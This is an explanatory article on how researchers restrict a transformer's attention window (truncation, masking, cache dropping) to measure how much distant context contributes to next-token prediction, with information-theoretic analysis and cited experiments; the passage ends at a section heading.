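# Restricting the attention window of a transformer to test whether distant context matters for prediction

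## Background: attention, context and prediction error

Researchers restrict a model's attention window to find out how much of the preceding sequence its predictions depend on. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, and it predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Researchers let it use only the most recent items and measure how much worse its predictions become. If they are clearly worse, researchers usually conclude that the model needed the distant items. They have run versions of this test on written language, birdsong and music.

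### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary in their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

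The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, which is 0.82 nats (using natural logarithms) or 1.18 bits (using base two). If it is "that", the loss is 2.53 nats, or 3.64 bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens.

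Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Suppose three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits (1.386 nats), and the perplexity is 2² = e^1.386 = 4. A model that always divided its probability equally among four tokens, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Some papers report loss and others report perplexity. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities, so 0.01 nats of extra loss means about 1% more perplexity, whatever the initial loss.

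### How a transformer uses earlier tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. Most language models now keep only the half of the design that generates text, which *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains step by step.

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers fixed in training. A self-attention layer then updates the vector at every position by mixing in material from earlier positions. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The query at position i is there to compare with the keys at other positions, and the value at position j is what that position contributes. The computation at position i runs like this:

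1. Take the dot product of the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every available position j, including i itself, and divide by the square root of the length of the key vector. This gives a score for each j. (The division keeps scores from growing so large that training stalls.)
2. Apply the softmax: exponentiate each score and divide by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are the attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
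3. Add up the values, each multiplied by its weight: Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Another learned matrix reshapes the sum, and the layer adds it to the vector already at position i.

During training, the network processes all positions of a text at once, so without a causal mask a position could attend to the token it is supposed to predict. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives that position a weight of exactly zero. An experimenter can hide distant *earlier* tokens in the same way. This is one way to narrow the attention window, the number of most recent tokens a position may attend to in one layer. Because the remaining weights must still add up to 1, hiding one token also changes how much the layer takes from all the others. In the example, hiding the first of the three tokens raises the weights on the other two from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27.

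Each layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can weight the same context differently. The 2017 model had eight heads per attention layer, in stacks of six layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in each of 126 layers. Between the attention steps, a small feedforward network processes each position separately, so attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another.

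Attention can carry information between positions in stages. If position 10 attends to position 5 in the first layer, and position 15 attends to position 10 in the second, information about token 5 can reach position 15 even if position 15 never attends to position 5.

The attention scores above don't depend on word order, so transformers have to add this information through position encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values to each token's vector, based on the token's position in the sequence. Other models learn a vector for each position or include the distance between two tokens in the attention computation.

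Because of the causal mask, later tokens cannot change what the network computed at earlier positions. A model generating text can therefore cache the old keys and values and compute only those of the newest token. Above the first layer, each cached key and value already contains information from the tokens before it, so deleting the oldest cache entries is not the same as never having read those tokens.

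Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts because the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting attention to a neighbourhood of r positions for very long sequences, to reduce computation rather than to test whether distant context matters. They noted that information might then need on the order of n/r steps to cross n tokens.

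### The test, and why attention weights cannot replace it

In its simplest form the test needs one trained model and one set of target tokens. The experimenter computes the loss on the targets with the full context, meaning all the preceding tokens the model is given when nothing is restricted. Then comes a second run with only the last n tokens, and a subtraction:

window effect = loss with the last n tokens − loss with the full context

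The targets have to be the same in both runs because some tokens are much harder to predict than others. The model has to be the same because a different one might be better or worse overall.

In Jurafsky and Martin's example sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys". In an invented case, a model gives "are" a probability of 0.4 after the whole opening and 0.1 after "the cabinet" alone. The loss on that token then rises from 1.32 to 3.32 bits, a window effect of 2 bits. If it is the only token in a hundred whose loss changes, the average rises by just 0.02 bits, or about 1.4% in perplexity, so a small average increase can come from large increases on a few tokens.

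A large attention weight on a distant token does not settle whether that token mattered to the prediction, and the equations are enough to see why. Reading the weights may still seem simpler than restricting the window, because the model computes them anyway. Vaswani and colleagues printed some and suggested that self-attention might make models easier to interpret. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the word "it", in a sentence about a chicken and a road, has large weights on "chicken" and "road", where a human reader would also look.

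A position receives the value vector multiplied by the attention weight. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.3, five times as long. Later layers may then cancel this contribution or leave it unused. Above the first layer, the mixing described earlier also means that the weight applies to a vector that already holds information from other tokens, not just one word. Even if the word's own information gets through and has an influence, it may be redundant. A name from two pages back can receive a large weight although the previous sentence repeats it, and deleting the distant mention would then not increase the prediction error.

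A token mattered to a prediction if the prediction would have been different without it. Ablation tests this by removing something and seeing whether the effect disappears. Restricting the attention window is a form of ablation that removes the more distant context.

### From guessing letters to truncating context

The idea is older than neural language models. In 1951 Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how well a person could guess the next letter of a text as the number of known letters grew. The subject guessed at each place until the guess was right, with the space counting as a 27th letter, and could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. Shannon took a hundred samples of fifteen letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, which covered everything from no known letters to fourteen, and added a test with a hundred known letters. The first guess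 was right 36 times in 100 with two letters known, 58 times with five, 60 with fourteen and 80 with a hundred. (The counts wobble, as one would expect with so few samples. Thirteen known letters gave 72.)

Shannon then used the guesses to calculate bounds on the entropy of English, the average uncertainty about the next letter. In present terms, this is the loss of the best possible predictor. The upper bound comes from imagining an exact twin of the subject who is given only the number of guesses each letter took. The twin could recover the text by making the same guesses in the same order, so the list of numbers contains all the information in the text. The entropy of the guess numbers, taken one at a time, therefore cannot be below that of the text. The bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per letter with fourteen known letters, and 0.6 and 1.3 with a hundred.

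Those ranges overlap slightly, and Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, using rough calculations to extend it to a human one. Still, the direction of the effect is clear, because an ideal predictor can ignore extra letters, so having them never makes its predictions worse, though this isn't guaranteed for a trained network.

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) replaced Shannon's human subject with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and stores what it retains in an internal state of fixed size. They trained it normally on Wall Street Journal articles (the Penn Treebank corpus) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2). At test time they truncated the context to the last n tokens, with n ranging from 5 to 1,000. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value at about 150 tokens on the news text and 250 on Wikipedia.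 They concluded that the model had an effective context of about 200 tokens. Changing the network's size or training settings affected its overall performance but not the shape of the curve of perplexity against n.

The average included words that needed very different amounts of context. Predicting determiners such as "the" took only about the last ten tokens, while common words took about 50 and rare words more than 200.

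Khandelwal and colleagues also altered the context without shortening it. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back did not change the loss, but replacing them with random text did. The LSTM was therefore using which words had occurred there but not their order, and the researchers took this as a sign that it kept only a rough impression of the topic. A further experiment fits that reading. For words that had already appeared in the context, but only more than 50 tokens earlier, deleting those appearances raised perplexity on those words by 2%, while deleting the whole distant context raised it by 12%.

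The figure of 200 depends on the choice of a 1% margin, and a stricter margin would give a longer context. The LSTM had also never trained on truncated or shuffled text, so Khandelwal and colleagues treated the performance losses they measured as upper bounds. In their 2018 test, truncating the context to 13 tokens raised perplexity by 25%. In 2017, Ciprian Chelba and colleagues had trained an LSTM on short contexts from the start, and with 13 tokens its perplexity was only about 8% higher than with unlimited context. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, later made the mismatch between training and evaluation their main objection to the method.

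The number describes small recurrent networks and is now out of date, though the procedure is still used. For the transformers that Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, the curve flattened only at around 2,000 tokens.

### Three claims to keep apart

A rise in loss under a shorter context can be evidence for three different claims. The first is that the text contains long-range dependencies, meaning that distant tokens help to predict the next one even when the recent tokens are known. The second is that a particular model uses those distant tokens when it predicts. The third is that the model gets the information by attending directly to the distant tokens from the position where it makes the prediction.

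An account book might list payments over several pages and then print their total. The total depends on the early payments, which can't be inferred from the last few lines, so the text has a long-range dependency whether or not any model can use it. A model that cannot add won't predict the total any better after seeing the first page. A model that can add might attend from the last line to every payment. It might also keep a running sum as it reads and pass it from position to position, in which case the final prediction depends on the first page even though the model never attends to it from the last line. The LSTM of 2018 could work only in the second way because it had no attention. Any information it used from 150 tokens back had to pass through its internal state, one token at a time.

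## What a rise in prediction error can show

How much prediction error rises when the attention window is restricted depends on both the text and the model. Starting with a predictor that makes no avoidable errors, and then adding those errors back, helps separate their effects.

### The ideal predictor

Let X be the next token, R the recent tokens that remain in the window, and D the distant tokens that the restriction removes. The true distribution p(X | R) describes how often each token follows R across all the texts in which R might occur. The distribution p(X | R, D) describes how often each token follows R in only those texts where D comes before R. An ideal predictor uses these frequencies as its probabilities.

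With the short context, its average loss is the conditional entropy H(X | R), the uncertainty about the next token that remains after reading R. With the full context it is H(X | R, D). Subtracting one from the other gives the window effect:

ideal window effect = H(X | R) − H(X | R, D) = I(X; D | R)

The last expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the distant tokens add about the next token beyond what the recent tokens provide. It is never negative, because extra context cannot make an ideal predictor worse.

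Suppose half the letters in a collection open with "Dear Anna" and half with "Dear Boris", and every letter repeats the name in its last line. If the lines just before the end give no hint of the name, an ideal predictor has a loss of 1 bit on it without seeing the opening and zero after seeing it. The conditional mutual information is then 1 bit. If the second-to-last sentence also contains the name, the opening adds no information and the conditional mutual information is zero, although the opening matches the ending as reliably as before.

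*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) tracks the remaining uncertainty about the next symbol as the context grows one symbol at a time. For a source whose statistics stay the same over time, each added symbol lowers this uncertainty or leaves it unchanged, and the uncertainty converges to a limit. The ideal window effect is the sum of the drops beyond the window. An observer who uses too short a context will mistake regularities that depend on more distant symbols for randomness.

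Those drops can be small on average even when the dependencies are very long. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that if the whole past shares I bits of information with the whole future, an ideal predictor limited to the last ℓ symbols has an average loss at most I/ℓ bits above that of one that sees the entire past. This is because a surprising symbol reveals information about the past that the predictor lacked, and the symbol is then inside the window for the predictions that follow. After enough surprises, the window contains nearly all the information the past provides about the future.

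Sharan and colleagues give the example of a source that repeats a fixed string of zeros and ones forever. If the string has 1,000 symbols, the past determines only which of 1,000 places the source has reached, so the mutual information I between past and future is about 10 bits. For a window of the last 100 symbols, the ideal window effect is therefore at most 0.1 bits per symbol. The bound is useful only where I is finite. Sharan and colleagues also concluded from their proof that average loss is a poor measure when long memory is of interest, because a predictor without long memory can do well on it.

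### Two mismatch terms for a real model

A trained model has its own probabilities q in place of the true ones. Its loss on any token splits into two parts:

−log q = −log p + log(p/q)

Averaged over the text, the first part is the conditional entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is the extra loss that comes from predicting with the wrong probabilities. Like the conditional mutual information, it is never negative. Call it K_short when the model has only R, and K_full when it has R and D. Subtracting the full-context loss from the short-context loss then gives:

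window effect = I(X; D | R) + K_short − K_full

Some invented values, in bits per token, show how far the window effect can be from the dependency in the text:

| Model | I(X; D \| R) | K_short | K_full | Window effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal predictor | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Handles shortened input badly | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cannot use the distant tokens | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
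| Predicts worse on long input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

In the second row, part of the rise in loss comes from input unlike anything in the model's training data, which is the basis of O'Connor and Andreas's objection.

Some direct evidence suggests that mismatch under short contexts varies a lot between models. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four language models on the same web text fell as the context grew. Below about 100 characters, their losses differed considerably. The entropy of the text doesn't depend on the model, so apart from differences in tokenization, the variation must come from mismatch. Training may explain it, because the training objective sums the losses over thousands of tokens, and the first few dozen characters contribute little to the sum.

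O'Connor and Andreas give an extreme example of the third row. A text gives the hash of a user's password (a scrambled code computed from the password) and later gives the password itself. In principle, the hash nearly determines the password, because a predictor could try every possible password until one produced that code. No efficient predictor can do this, so the window effect is zero even though the conditional mutual information is large.

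The equation shows where the missing information goes. If a model ignores D completely, its loss is the same in both runs, so K_full must equal I(X; D | R) + K_short. Whatever the model fails to extract from the distant tokens turns up as mismatch under the full context. (This is the reason for the narrower notion of usable information, which counts only what a given class of models can learn to extract.)

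More context can also make prediction worse. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, split the loss in the same way and argued that the two parts move in opposite directions as context grows. The ideal predictor's loss falls, but the model has a more complicated distribution to learn. They trained small GPT-2-type models on between 200 and 750 million tokens of web text, with a range of context lengths. For each amount of data, the loss on new text went up once the context passed a best length, and that length grew with the amount of data.

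*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) reports the same pattern in an hourly time series. The loss on test data fell from about 0.82 with two hours of history to 0.73 with 32 hours, and rose slightly with longer histories. For an ideal predictor, older readings can't make the next one harder to predict, so the rise must come from mismatch. Both experiments required a separate model for each context length, so the two mismatch terms belong to different models, but the arithmetic is the same.

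Since neither mismatch can be negative, the equation also yields two one-sided limits:

I(X; D | R) ≥ window effect − K_short

I(X; D | R) ≤ window effect + K_full

Someone who wants to show that a text has long-range dependencies therefore has to worry mostly about how well the model predicts from the short context, because poor use of the full context only makes the estimate too low. For someone who wants to show that a text lacks them, a flat curve is weak evidence unless the model uses long contexts well. Kavian and colleagues were careful about this when a second analysis showed no reliable improvement beyond 24 hours of history. They described 24 hours as the dominant scale of useful memory for their models, but did not conclude that older readings carry no information.

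Nobody knows p for natural text, so neither mismatch can be measured directly. Each measured loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but the difference between the losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the entropies.

### Correlation without dependency

Measuring how strongly distant symbols are related in the text itself, without a model, is different from measuring whether distant context matters for prediction. A very simple source is enough to show the difference.

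The source produces a sequence of As and Bs. At each step it repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Over a long run, A and B are equally common.

Two symbols five steps apart are the same if the chain switches an even number of times between them, which has probability (1 + 0.8⁵)/2, or about 0.664. A predictor given only the symbol five steps back therefore has a loss of 0.921 bits, compared with 1 bit when given no symbols. The difference, 0.079 bits, is the mutual information between the two symbols.

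But the next symbol depends only on the previous one. A predictor given the previous symbol has a loss of 0.469 bits, and adding the symbol five steps back, or the entire history, does not lower it. The ideal window effect is therefore zero for any window that contains at least one symbol. The distant symbol correlates with the next one only because its influence has passed through every symbol in between. Researchers have found the same gap between mutual information and useful context in birdsong.

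A badly trained model that predicts each symbol in the chain using only the symbol five steps back has a loss of 0.921 bits with the full context. If the experimenter keeps only the last symbol, the model can't see the one it relies on, so it assigns equal probability to each possible symbol and its loss rises to 1 bit. The window effect is 0.079 bits, although the text has no dependency beyond one symbol. In the equation, K_short is 0.531 and K_full is 0.452. The experimenter can correctly conclude that this model uses distant context, but not that the source requires it.

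The opposite error is also possible, because a search for correlated pairs can miss a dependency that the window effect reveals. Suppose a source starts with 100 random bits, and each later bit is 1 exactly when the previous bit and the bit 100 steps back differ. Each of those two bits has zero mutual information with the new bit, but together they determine it. An ideal predictor therefore has a loss of 1 bit given the last 99 bits and a loss of zero given the last 100.

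### A maximum range or a shared hidden variable

If a source like the two-symbol chain has a maximum range, the ideal loss must stop falling once the context reaches that range. Scheibner and colleagues turned this into an argument about English. They write the probability of a text as a product of factors, each involving only characters near one another. Suppose the greatest distance between two characters in the same factor is r. Once the last r characters are fixed, the product splits into one part that depends on the more distant characters and another that depends on the next character, so changing the distant characters cannot change the next one's probabilities. The ideal loss is therefore the same for every context longer than r.

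If the ideal loss is still falling at some context length, the interactions between characters reach at least that far. In several kinds of English text, the measured loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, and Scheibner and colleagues concluded that characters interact directly across nearly that distance. This inference is weakest in going from the measured loss to the ideal loss, because the gap between them could also shrink as the context grows. The three best models had nearly the same loss beyond 1,000 characters, which makes large errors specific to one model less likely, but models with similar designs and training data might share their errors.

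The researchers also measured the mutual information between pairs of characters, but noted that it can't establish direct interaction by itself, as the two-symbol chain illustrates. The way it declined with distance still suggests long-range interactions. In the chain, mutual information falls by about a third with each step, and less than a billionth of a bit is left at fifty steps. In the web text, it fell as a small power of the distance and was still detectable across thousands of characters. Simple one-dimensional models produce that kind of decline only if their interactions are long-range.

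The loss can also keep falling for another reason. For example, the writer of each text might secretly pick one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and record a long series of tosses. No toss affects any other, but the earlier tosses help predict the next one because they are evidence about which coin the writer is using. The ideal loss starts at 1 bit and moves towards 0.971 bits as the evidence accumulates, and it never quite stops falling.

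Scheibner and colleagues considered this alternative for English, where something like a document's topic would play the role of the coin. It is consistent with their mathematics, because a reader who sees only the tosses, and averages over the two coins, has to describe them with interactions of unlimited range. But if the alternative is right, those interactions belong only to the description, and nothing in the text connects distant words with each other. According to *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014), the overwhelming majority of sources with a finite number of hidden states have no maximum range of interaction between their visible symbols.

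They argued that if distant context helped only by identifying the topic, the loss should level off as the context grows, at the uncertainty that remains once the topic is known. In some kinds of text they saw no levelling off. For the topic explanation to hold there, the remaining uncertainty would have to be under half a bit per character, which is very low for words drawn from a topic.

A richer hidden variable might do better. In De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, each document has its own variant of a common grammar, and its sentences are independent of one another for a reader who knows that variant. Every grammar rule has a switch that may differ between documents, and the first use of a rule reveals how its switch is set. The loss from not knowing the grammar is exactly the information that the next token will reveal about it:

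I(η; X | D_K) = I(η; D_{K+1}) − I(η; D_K)

Here η stands for the hidden grammar, D_K for the K tokens read so far, and D_{K+1} for those tokens together with X. Since each new rule reveals one bit, this loss equals the expected number of new rules at the next token. New rules become rarer only slowly as the document goes on, so the loss also falls slowly. A single coin can't produce this slow decline, because a few hundred tosses nearly always identify the coin.

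De Giuli fitted this model to the published curves of Scheibner and colleagues, and the fit was very close over much of their length. On the web text, the fitted loss levels off at 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character, depending on the language model, which is higher than Scheibner and colleagues thought possible. The fit is least convincing at the end of the curves. For two of the four language models, the measured loss kept falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while the fitted curve was already nearly flat. De Giuli also read the data off the printed figures by hand and adjusted some fits manually. The result makes a hidden variable a serious candidate, but it doesn't rule out direct connections.

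An experiment by O'Connor and Andreas suggests that general topic accounts for only part of the benefit of distant text. They trained models with 512 tokens of earlier context replaced by the 512 tokens that came just before them in the same Wikipedia article. The replacement text should have much the same subject and style, but using it removed 55% of the benefit of the original tokens for predictions up to 256 tokens later, and 69% for predictions 256 to 512 tokens later. Topic could account for more of the benefit if it changes quickly within an article.

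A shared topic is still a long-range dependency, but of a different kind from the total in an account book. A reader can identify a document's topic from almost any long stretch of it, while the total depends on the specific payments being added.

### In what sense the test is causal

The model and the target tokens are the same in both runs, so the restriction causes the window effect. Comparing tokens near the start of documents with tokens near the end would give much weaker evidence, because openings and endings differ in many ways besides the amount of preceding context.

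A rise in prediction error supports the claim that restricting the attention window made the model's predictions on these texts worse. This includes any harm from the restriction disturbing the model in ways unrelated to missing information, which it may do. The rise doesn't show whether the information travelled by direct attention or through the positions in between. It also doesn't support claims about the writer, since deleting the first page from a model's input doesn't show what the author would have written after a different first page.

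Drawing a conclusion about the text also requires assuming that the model predicts well with both the full and the restricted window, so that the two mismatch terms are small. Even then, the conclusion is about statistical dependence, not causation. In the series of coin tosses, restricting the window raises even an ideal predictor's error, although no toss causes another.

### Needed, used and sufficient

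The rise in error from restricting the window measures how much the model needs the distant tokens, which is easy to confuse with whether it uses them or whether they are sufficient. Distant tokens are *needed* if the model predicts worse without them, given the tokens that remain. The model *uses* them if they influence its prediction when it has the full context. They are *sufficient* if the model can predict well from them alone.

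Take again a letter that opens with "Dear Anna", repeats the name in the sentence before the last, and ends with it. Suppose a model gives "Anna" these probabilities at the end:

| What the model can see | Probability of "Anna" | Rise in loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both earlier mentions | 0.90 | 0 |
| Only the recent mention | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Only the opening | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 4.17 |

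Either mention is nearly enough for the prediction on its own, so losing one makes little difference. A restricted window always removes the opening and keeps the recent mention, so it raises prediction error by only 0.08 bits. An experimenter might conclude from this that the model hardly attends to the opening.

The model might still be relying heavily on the opening. Changing the opening to "Dear Boris" and leaving the rest alone would test this. If the probability of "Anna" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the opening does influence the prediction. The loss has then risen by 0.58 bits, about seven times as much as when the opening was missing, though the size of this rise should be treated with some caution because a letter with conflicting names is itself unusual input. Deleting the recent mention instead would show that the model can use the opening, but it might do so only when the recent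 mention is gone.

In the extreme case of a repeating string of 1,000 symbols, the next symbol is always identical to the one 1,000 steps before it, so that distant symbol is enough for a perfect prediction. For a typical string, a few dozen recent symbols are also enough to identify the position in the string, which makes the distant symbol unnecessary. A model might use either method or both, and its loss with a window of 100 symbols could be nearly the same as with the full window.

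A rise in loss on a particular token shows that the restriction affected the prediction, but if the loss doesn't rise, the model may still have used the context it lost. Averaging over tokens can also hide effects. If distant context lowers the loss by 0.2 bits on half the tokens and raises it by 0.2 bits on the other half, the average window effect is zero even though the context affected every prediction.

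When two pieces of information are useful only together, the order in which they are removed affects where the prediction error rises. Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a long text containing two facts and a question that required both, then hid more and more of the text, starting from the beginning. The perplexity of the answer rose sharply when the more distant fact was hidden. There was no comparable rise when the nearer fact was hidden too, because the question was already unanswerable.

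## Ways to impose the limit, and how information gets around it

An experimenter can delete distant text from a transformer's input, mask attention to it, or discard the keys and values cached for it. After deletion, nothing in the network depends on the missing tokens. With the other two methods, the distant tokens can still influence the vectors at positions much closer to the target.

### Three procedures

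Truncation works on the input:

1. Choose a target token and take the n tokens just before it.
2. Run the model on those n tokens alone, computing every query, key and value afresh.
3. Record the loss on the target, then start again with the next target.

Truncating the input removes everything derived from the earlier tokens, so the model can use only the remaining tokens and what it learned in training. This takes a lot of computation because moving the window by one token changes the context available to every position in it, and the model must recompute every vector. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a single full-context run compares about 50 million query-key pairs per head in each layer. Truncating to 1,000 tokens for each of the last 9,000 targets takes about 4.5 billion comparisons, or 90 times as many.

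Researchers can save computation by scoring fewer targets. In *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) scored only the last token of each of 1,000 text segments and varied the number of tokens before it. Cutting a text into separate blocks and scoring every token takes even less computation, but tokens near the start of a block have hardly any context, and the average score mixes many context lengths.

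Masking leaves the text in place:

1. Feed in the whole text.
2. In every head of every layer, let position i attend to itself and the w − 1 positions before it. Set the scores of all other positions to minus infinity.
3. Apply the softmax as usual, finish the run and record the loss on every target.

This removes all attention links longer than w − 1 positions. One run is enough for all targets. With w = 1,000, it needs about 9.5 million pairs per head in each layer, a fifth of the full-context number, provided the software skips the forbidden pairs rather than computing and discarding them.

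Cache dropping happens while the model reads or generates one token at a time. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give this version:

1. Process the first W tokens and cache their keys and values.
2. Process the next token using the cache.
3. Add that token's key and value to the cache and delete the oldest entry.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text ends.

The old entries disappear, but the newer ones stay exactly as the model first computed them. The number of comparisons is about the same as with masking, and the cache stops growing, so the model stores 1,000 positions instead of 10,000. (The loss can also jump as soon as the text outgrows the cache, as Hugging Face's *Attention Sinks in LLMs for endless fluency* reports for a cache of 1,024 tokens.)

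Dropping cache entries in this way from the start of the text is equivalent to applying a mask with w = W + 1, apart from possible differences in how the software numbers positions, because each token attends to itself and the W positions before it. The two methods are not equivalent if the model first reads the text with full attention and the experimenter deletes the old entries afterwards. As Raschka notes in *sliding window attention*, a program can also apply a window mask and still keep the complete cache, so the size of the cache doesn't reveal how far back each position may attend.

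### Reach grows with every layer

A window limits how far information can move in one layer. The next layer can move it again. DeLise and Cromelin write R_l for the greatest distance from which a vector can have received anything after l layers. Before any attention, a vector depends only on its own token, and each layer adds at most w − 1 positions:

R₀ = 0

R_{l+1} = R_l + (w − 1)

R_L = L(w − 1)

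With three layers and w = 3, the prediction at position 20 can depend on token 14, six positions back, by way of positions 16 and 18, without any link longer than two. (Many papers round the total to Lw.)

In a deep model, masking alone can't impose a clean limit on total context, because information can travel further back with each layer. Suppose an experimenter wants a 32-layer model to use no token more than 100 positions back. If the mask lets each position attend to 100 earlier tokens, information can travel 32 × 100 = 3,200 positions. To keep the total within 100, each position may attend to only three earlier tokens per layer, which gives a reach of 96 (four would give 128). But a window this small also removes nearly all the direct links within the last 100 tokens, so a rise in loss would be weak evidence that the text beyond them matters.

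Even one layer with full attention can remove the limit. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a language model with full attention in its first layer and then in one layer after every three windowed ones, so the vectors that a windowed layer receives may already hold information from the entire preceding text. The paper still reports that replacing three-quarters of the full-attention layers with windowed ones harmed performance. Giving the windowed layers more key and value heads repaired most of the harm, and larger heads worked even better. Neither change lengthened the window, so the harm can't be attributed only to distant tokens being out of reach.

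Truncation therefore tests whether distant tokens matter to the prediction, and a mask in every layer tests whether long attention links matter. Running both can help. For example, a hypothetical model might have a loss of 3.00 bits with the full context, 3.20 with truncation to 500 tokens, and 3.05 with a 500-token mask. The distant tokens then reduce the loss by 0.20 bits, and the model keeps three-quarters of that reduction without any link longer than 499 positions. If truncation instead left the loss at 3.00 and the mask raised it to 3.20, the model would not need the distant tokens, and the rise would come from some disturbance that the mask caused.

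A rise in loss under the mask doesn't establish that the predicting position attends directly to distant tokens. The mask applies at every position, so it also cuts an indirect route, in which a token in the middle of the text attends far back and the last position attends to that token. Separating the two routes requires blocking only the last position's links to distant tokens, so that intermediate tokens can still relay information.

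In one small experiment, limiting each layer's attention to the five preceding tokens barely changed a transformer's average score on a grammar benchmark. Sun, Dillon and Iyyer (2022), in *How Much Do Modifications to Transformer Language Models Affect Their Ability to Learn...*, trained 16-layer transformers on about 80 million tokens of English Wikipedia, including one with ordinary attention and one with this limit. They tested both on BLiMP, a set of paired sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Averaged over twelve kinds of grammar, the restricted model scored 0.76 and the ordinary one 0.75. The restricted model did better on ellipsis (0.81 against 0.76) and slightly worse on subject-verb agreement (0.84 against 0.86).

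The result supports the conclusion that a model can learn this much grammar without direct attention beyond five tokens, at least if it trains that way from the beginning. It doesn't show that English grammar needs only five words of context, because stacked layers can keep the receptive field large, as Sun, Dillon and Iyyer noted. Sixteen layers can carry information across 64 or 80 tokens, depending on whether the five include the current token. The test sentences they print are about ten words long, so the restricted model could reach the start of nearly any such sentence within a few layers.

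Using windows that don't overlap can stop information from being relayed between them. If the mask divides the text into separate blocks and keeps the same blocks in every layer, information can't cross a block boundary. However, this creates the uneven context already mentioned, since the first token of each block has nothing before it. In *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2021) tried separate blocks in models that read a whole document at once instead of predicting the next token. Their model matched an established one with overlapping windows on questions about long documents, using half the computation for its initial training. Passing information between windows was apparently not essential there, but the comparison is imperfect because every question token in their question-answering models could exchange information with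 the entire document.

### What the cache remembers

With a mask, information from distant text can only move through the network in short steps. If the model instead reads the text with full attention and the experimenter deletes the old cache entries afterwards, the remaining entries may already contain information from the deleted text. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a practical form of this problem, in which a model must disregard a passage in a long text it has already read because the passage turns out to be false or malicious. They call all the later cache entries contaminated, because the model computed them after reading the passage, and found that deleting only the passage's own entries can fail completely.

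Removing a passage exactly means keeping the cache from before it and recomputing everything after it. Even for a short passage, the amount of recomputation depends on how much text follows. The time this took rose 17.6-fold as the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a test of distant context, the unwanted text comes first, so there is no earlier cache to keep and exact removal is the same as truncating the context.

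DeLise and Cromelin measured how much information from old text survives when the cache drops entries throughout processing. They gave five models a "secret code" near the start of a text, followed it with filler about trees, roads and weather, and then asked for the code. Each model had to rank four candidate answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The cache held 512 tokens. As controls, they ran each model on the full text and on the last 512 tokens alone, recomputed from scratch (truncation).

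When the code lay two tokens before the final 512, no cached entry for it remained when the model answered. (At one token before, the entry was still available, because the procedure deletes an entry only after processing the next token.) At two tokens, accuracy was 32% for the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models, 47% for the larger, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. With truncation, accuracy was near chance once the code was outside the window. The successful models must therefore have read the code from later tokens' entries.

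In a harder version, the text stated early on that the code would follow a certain marker, and the marker and code appeared at least 512 filler tokens later. More filler then pushed the code out of the cache as well, so by the end the early statement was more than 1,000 tokens back, or over two full caches. Glimmer still averaged 63% and Mistral 40%, while the other three stayed close to chance.

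Describing Glimmer under this procedure as "the model with 512 tokens of context" would badly understate the information available to it. The description would be nearly right for the smaller Qwen model, at least on this task. Mistral and Glimmer both have windowed layers in their published designs, and training with those layers may have led them to pass information along, but the five models also differ in size and training. A wrong answer doesn't prove that no information survived, since a cached state might hold information that the model can't use for this question.

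### Theoretical and effective reach

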